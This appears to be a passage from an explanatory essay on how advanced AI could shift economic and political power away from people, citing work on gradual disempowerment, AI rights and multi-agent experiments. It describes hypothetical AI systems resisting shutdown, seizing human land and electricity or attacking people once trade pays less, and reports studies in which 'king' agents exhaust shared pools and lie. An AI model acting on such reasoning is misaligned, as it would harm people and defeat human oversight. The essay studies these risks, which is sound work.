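| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is better than the person at both repairs and programming, but in the time it takes to do one repair, it could write five programs. The person could write only half a program in the time he takes to do one. Both therefore gain from trading at any rate between half a program and five programs per repair. At a rate of two, the person does two repairs in an hour and gets four programs, three more than he could have written himself. The AI gives four programs for repairs that would have taken it as long as writing ten, so it gains six.

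An essay on Econlib, an economics website, gives the example of a master weaver in nineteenth-century Lancashire. The master could wind yarn onto bobbins faster than his apprentice, but winding took time away from the loom, so the apprentice did it. The essay argues that people will keep work in the same way, because computing power is scarce and will have more valuable uses.

Ricardo's result compares trading with not trading and assumes that both sides keep what they have, so it doesn't cover theft. In the example, the AI gains six programs from each hour of the person's work. If his land and electricity could run another system that wrote 50 programs an hour, the AI would gain more by taking them than by trading, unless he or somebody else could make it lose at least 44 programs an hour for doing so.

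Comparative advantage does not guarantee a wage that people can live on. Suppose an AI does 20 repairs an hour and its time costs $10 an hour. Nobody will pay a person more than 50 cents for a repair, so a person who does two an hour can earn at most $1 an hour. If the price of the AI's time falls to $1 an hour, he can earn at most 10 cents. Repairs may still be his best-paid work, but he would need another way to pay for food and rent. Econlib cites a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to replicate human skills.

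How far wages would fall depends on how cheap computing becomes. The cost of running a system as capable as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. Econlib replies that physical limits allow transistor density to increase only about another 140-fold, and that demand for computing will grow as it gets cheaper. More expensive computing would raise the limit on human wages. But if computing is expensive because land and electricity are scarce, food and housing will probably be expensive too, since people need the same resources.

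Horses still had a comparative advantage in some tasks after the car was invented, but Europe now has about 90 per cent fewer horses than in 1890. Unlike horses, many people own property, and most can vote for taxes and benefits. They could live well without wages if AI made the economy rich enough, as long as whoever controlled the AI respected their property and votes.

### Self-sufficiency and unequal power

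A person who wants to dominate others needs allies, because a few weaker people can overpower almost anyone. A large nation, however, can defeat a small one without help, then use the conquered land and factories to become stronger. It can also manage without foreigners, as Japan largely did for more than two centuries under the Tokugawa shoguns. Advanced AI might be more like a nation than a person in both respects, and its power might grow with every computer it acquired.

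AI systems might also form something like a tribe. They can exchange information much faster with each other than with people, so they might do most of their business among themselves and have little reason to keep good relations with humans. In that case, AI systems could cooperate very well with each other and still treat people the way European empires treated Africans.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge was more hopeful in a talk in San Diego in December 2025. He argued that competition often produces cooperation, because groups whose members help each other defeat individuals who fight alone. He thinks kindness, friendship and anger at cheats evolved this way, and that many competing AI systems might develop something similar.

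Millidge expects this only if the parties have roughly equal power, gain from dealing with each other, and remember who has cheated. He acknowledges that differences in power between AI systems might become very large. But he thinks coalitions could restrain an AI that is stronger than any single rival, until it becomes stronger than all of them together.

This is plausible for AI systems of similar strength. It applies much less to people, who may be too weak to matter to any coalition. Commenters on the talk also doubted that coalitions of AI systems would include people. One compared such systems to companies, whose reputations and agreements are useful, but added that a world of only companies would be dead. Millidge himself wants to find ways for people to take part, including devices that connect their brains directly to computers. If these devices worked, they might make people more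 useful to the coalition, but they wouldn't help anyone who couldn't get one.

### When institutions stop needing people

People could lose their bargaining power without any AI attacking them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they can't function without human participation. People steer these institutions deliberately by voting or boycotting companies. But the institutions also have to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably willing to work, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than voting or boycotts.

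In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Businesses therefore have to attract human workers and satisfy human customers. If AI replaced the workers, wages would fall, and unless governments redistributed a great deal of money, people would have less to spend. Firms would then have more reason to supply what AI-run businesses wanted to buy.

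States have depended on people for taxes, administration and armies. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies and used machines to keep order would have less to fear from its citizens. This is close to the first row of the franchise model, in which the poor can never revolt, so they get nothing. Revenue that doesn't depend on citizens' work doesn't always have this effect, though. Norway has remained democratic despite enormous oil revenues, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil.

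Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. A belief that destroys the people who hold it usually dies with them, much as a parasite that kills its host too quickly may fail to spread. If AI systems could pass on ideas without human help, such a belief could keep spreading after the people who held it were gone.

They describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people remain rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. People would then resemble cattle on an industrial farm, living inside a system they neither understand nor influence, except that nobody would need them.

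In *Gradual Disempowerment*, each loss of human influence makes the next one more likely. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts treat technology as the main force in history and leave out conflict. Jedlička argues that losses also provoke resistance, and that people may act on what they expect long before it happens, just as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank. Workers who expected AI to replace them might strike, or elect a government that restricted it, while employers still needed them.

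This is a good reason to doubt that the process would run smoothly to its end. It doesn't refute the claim that institutions treat people better when they need them, and a strike would work only if institutions still needed the strikers. Much therefore depends on whether people act early. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make early action hard, since firms and countries that keep people may lose to those that replace them. They also expect AI companies to spend some of their profits influencing politics.

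### Contracts and property for AI systems

For now, people have far more power over AI systems than the systems have over them. Developers can retrain, copy or delete a model without asking it. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that people would be safer if they gave up some of this power.

Salib and Goldstein consider future AI systems that can carry out long-term plans and have goals their makers didn't intend. People would want to shut such a system down, and it would want to stop them. They model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting means trying to disable the other side.

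One proposal is to give AI systems the basic legal rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them. Without such rights, people can take an AI's work and then refuse to pay, as an employer might cheat a labourer of his wages. The rights would let humans and AI systems make many small deals, each risking little at a time, so both would lose future gains if they fought.

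Suppose trade with people is worth 10 units a year to an AI, and it values each year at 95 per cent of the one before. Permanent peace is then worth 200 units. If attacking would bring it 150 units after allowing for the risk of defeat, it should keep trading. But if people's work loses half its value, peace is worth only 100 units, and the AI does better by attacking. Clark's whale owner makes the same calculation when he compares a yearly catch with killing the whole stock.

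Contract rights could therefore keep the peace as long as each side had enough to sell. But they might also shorten that period, because an AI that can own property can save and invest, and it may grow richer and harder to defeat while people's work loses value. People could try to bargain early for a permanent share of the proceeds, but Soares's objection applies, since they might not be able to tell whether the AI would keep its promise. A court could enforce the promise only if it could still compel the AI to obey.

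#### AI minds with nothing to sell

Nobody knows whether any AI system has interests of its own. If some do, the right to make contracts would mainly help systems with scarce skills. An outdated model that no one wanted to hire could legally own property but would have no way to earn any. If it cost $2 an hour to run, it would depend on someone else to pay.

Even a skilled AI might have little bargaining power, because it would be easy to replace. Suppose a model earned $10 an hour and cost $2 an hour to run. Anyone allowed to run another copy could undercut it at $9, and competition would push the price down towards $2. Developers could also train models to accept low pay and never refuse work, much as breeders select chickens that keep growing in poor conditions. A right to refuse work would then give those models little protection.

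Salib and Goldstein also consider a right not to be needlessly harmed, which the law already gives to some animals. They think it would do little for human safety. It would matter much more to an AI that could suffer and had nothing to sell, but people would have no selfish reason to grant it. Such an AI would need advocates, and AI systems that owned property might be able to advocate for it if they cared about minds like their own.

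### Do AI systems favour each other?

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, tested whether existing language models favour text written by language models. They took human-written descriptions of 109 products from a shopping website. GPT-4 reduced each description to a list of features, which a model used to write a new description. Another model saw both versions and recommended which product to buy. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, because some models tend to choose whichever option comes first.

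The 2024 version also tested abstracts of scientific papers. The version published in 2025 added film summaries and used five models as both writers and choosers. For products, every model chose GPT-4's descriptions over the human ones between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, while human judges chose them only 36 per cent of the time. The results for abstracts are harder to interpret because people in the 2024 version also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, which may have been better.

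This isn't necessarily the in-group favouritism that people show. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the published data to test whether models preferred their own writing to that of other models. The extra preference averaged 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance, and a 5-point preference would almost certainly have been detected. The models seem to share a taste in prose without recognising and rewarding their own writing.

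A human seller can satisfy that preference by asking a model to write the advertisement. Laurito and colleagues warn that paying for the model would become a kind of tax on doing business. Human sellers would be even worse off if only AI-run competitors could use the best models.

Models can instead be biased against an AI system when it openly asks for help. *PowerBench* (2026) compared how models answered the same request from a person and from an AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts on its own. The models refused the agent more often, especially when granting the request would have shifted power. On those requests, the gap was larger for more capable models. This is some evidence that AI systems don't simply side with each other, though it may reflect how developers have trained them to treat other agents, which developers could change.

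#### How strong agents treat weaker ones

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tests eleven language models in a game about a shared resource. Four copies of the same model draw on a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to $120, so together they can take $60 a round without shrinking the pool. If they leave less than $12, the pool is gone. In the equal version, each can take up to $30 a round. In another, one agent is a "king" who moves last and can take everything that remains.

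Each agent earns a third of what it takes and a quarter of what the group leaves. If an agent takes $3 more, it earns $1, but all four members, including that agent, lose 75 cents each. The agent immediately gains a net 25 cents, while the other three lose a total of $2.25.

When power was equal, GPT-5 kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run. With a king, the pool never lasted that long and survived 3.8 rounds on average. Across all eleven models, a king reduced the share of runs that reached the end by 73 per cent, and a king who could also lie about the size of the pool reduced it by 87 per cent. But GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash kept the pool going in every run where the king couldn't lie.

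The greedy kings also hurt themselves. With GPT-4o-mini, the king took 96 per cent of what the others left, and all four agents together earned about $42. Under equal rules, each earned about $258. Six of the models also answered separate questions about whether taking everything at once or preserving the pool pays better, and they got at least 92 per cent right. They could work out the better policy but often didn't follow it when they had the power to take more.

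Borah ran each version only five times per model, and the weaker agents couldn't talk, punish the king or form a coalition. They were also copies of the same model in a weaker role, so the game doesn't show how a more capable AI would treat a less capable one.

*When Agents Lie* (2026) comes closer to that, because it mixed different models in repeated games. In one game, a Llama agent in a group of Claude agents earned 0.02 units on average, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. The Llama agent believed the other agents' announcements, and it lost more when it had more information. Claude and GPT agents earned equal amounts when paired. The gaps were much smaller in most of the other games, so the rules mattered as well as the models.

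Knowledge can also give one agent an advantage over another of equal ability. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had an AI supplier bargain with an AI purchaser and changed only what the supplier knew. When the supplier knew the highest price the purchaser could pay, it used that knowledge to get a better deal. When the supplier had a moderate information advantage, the two sometimes failed to agree.
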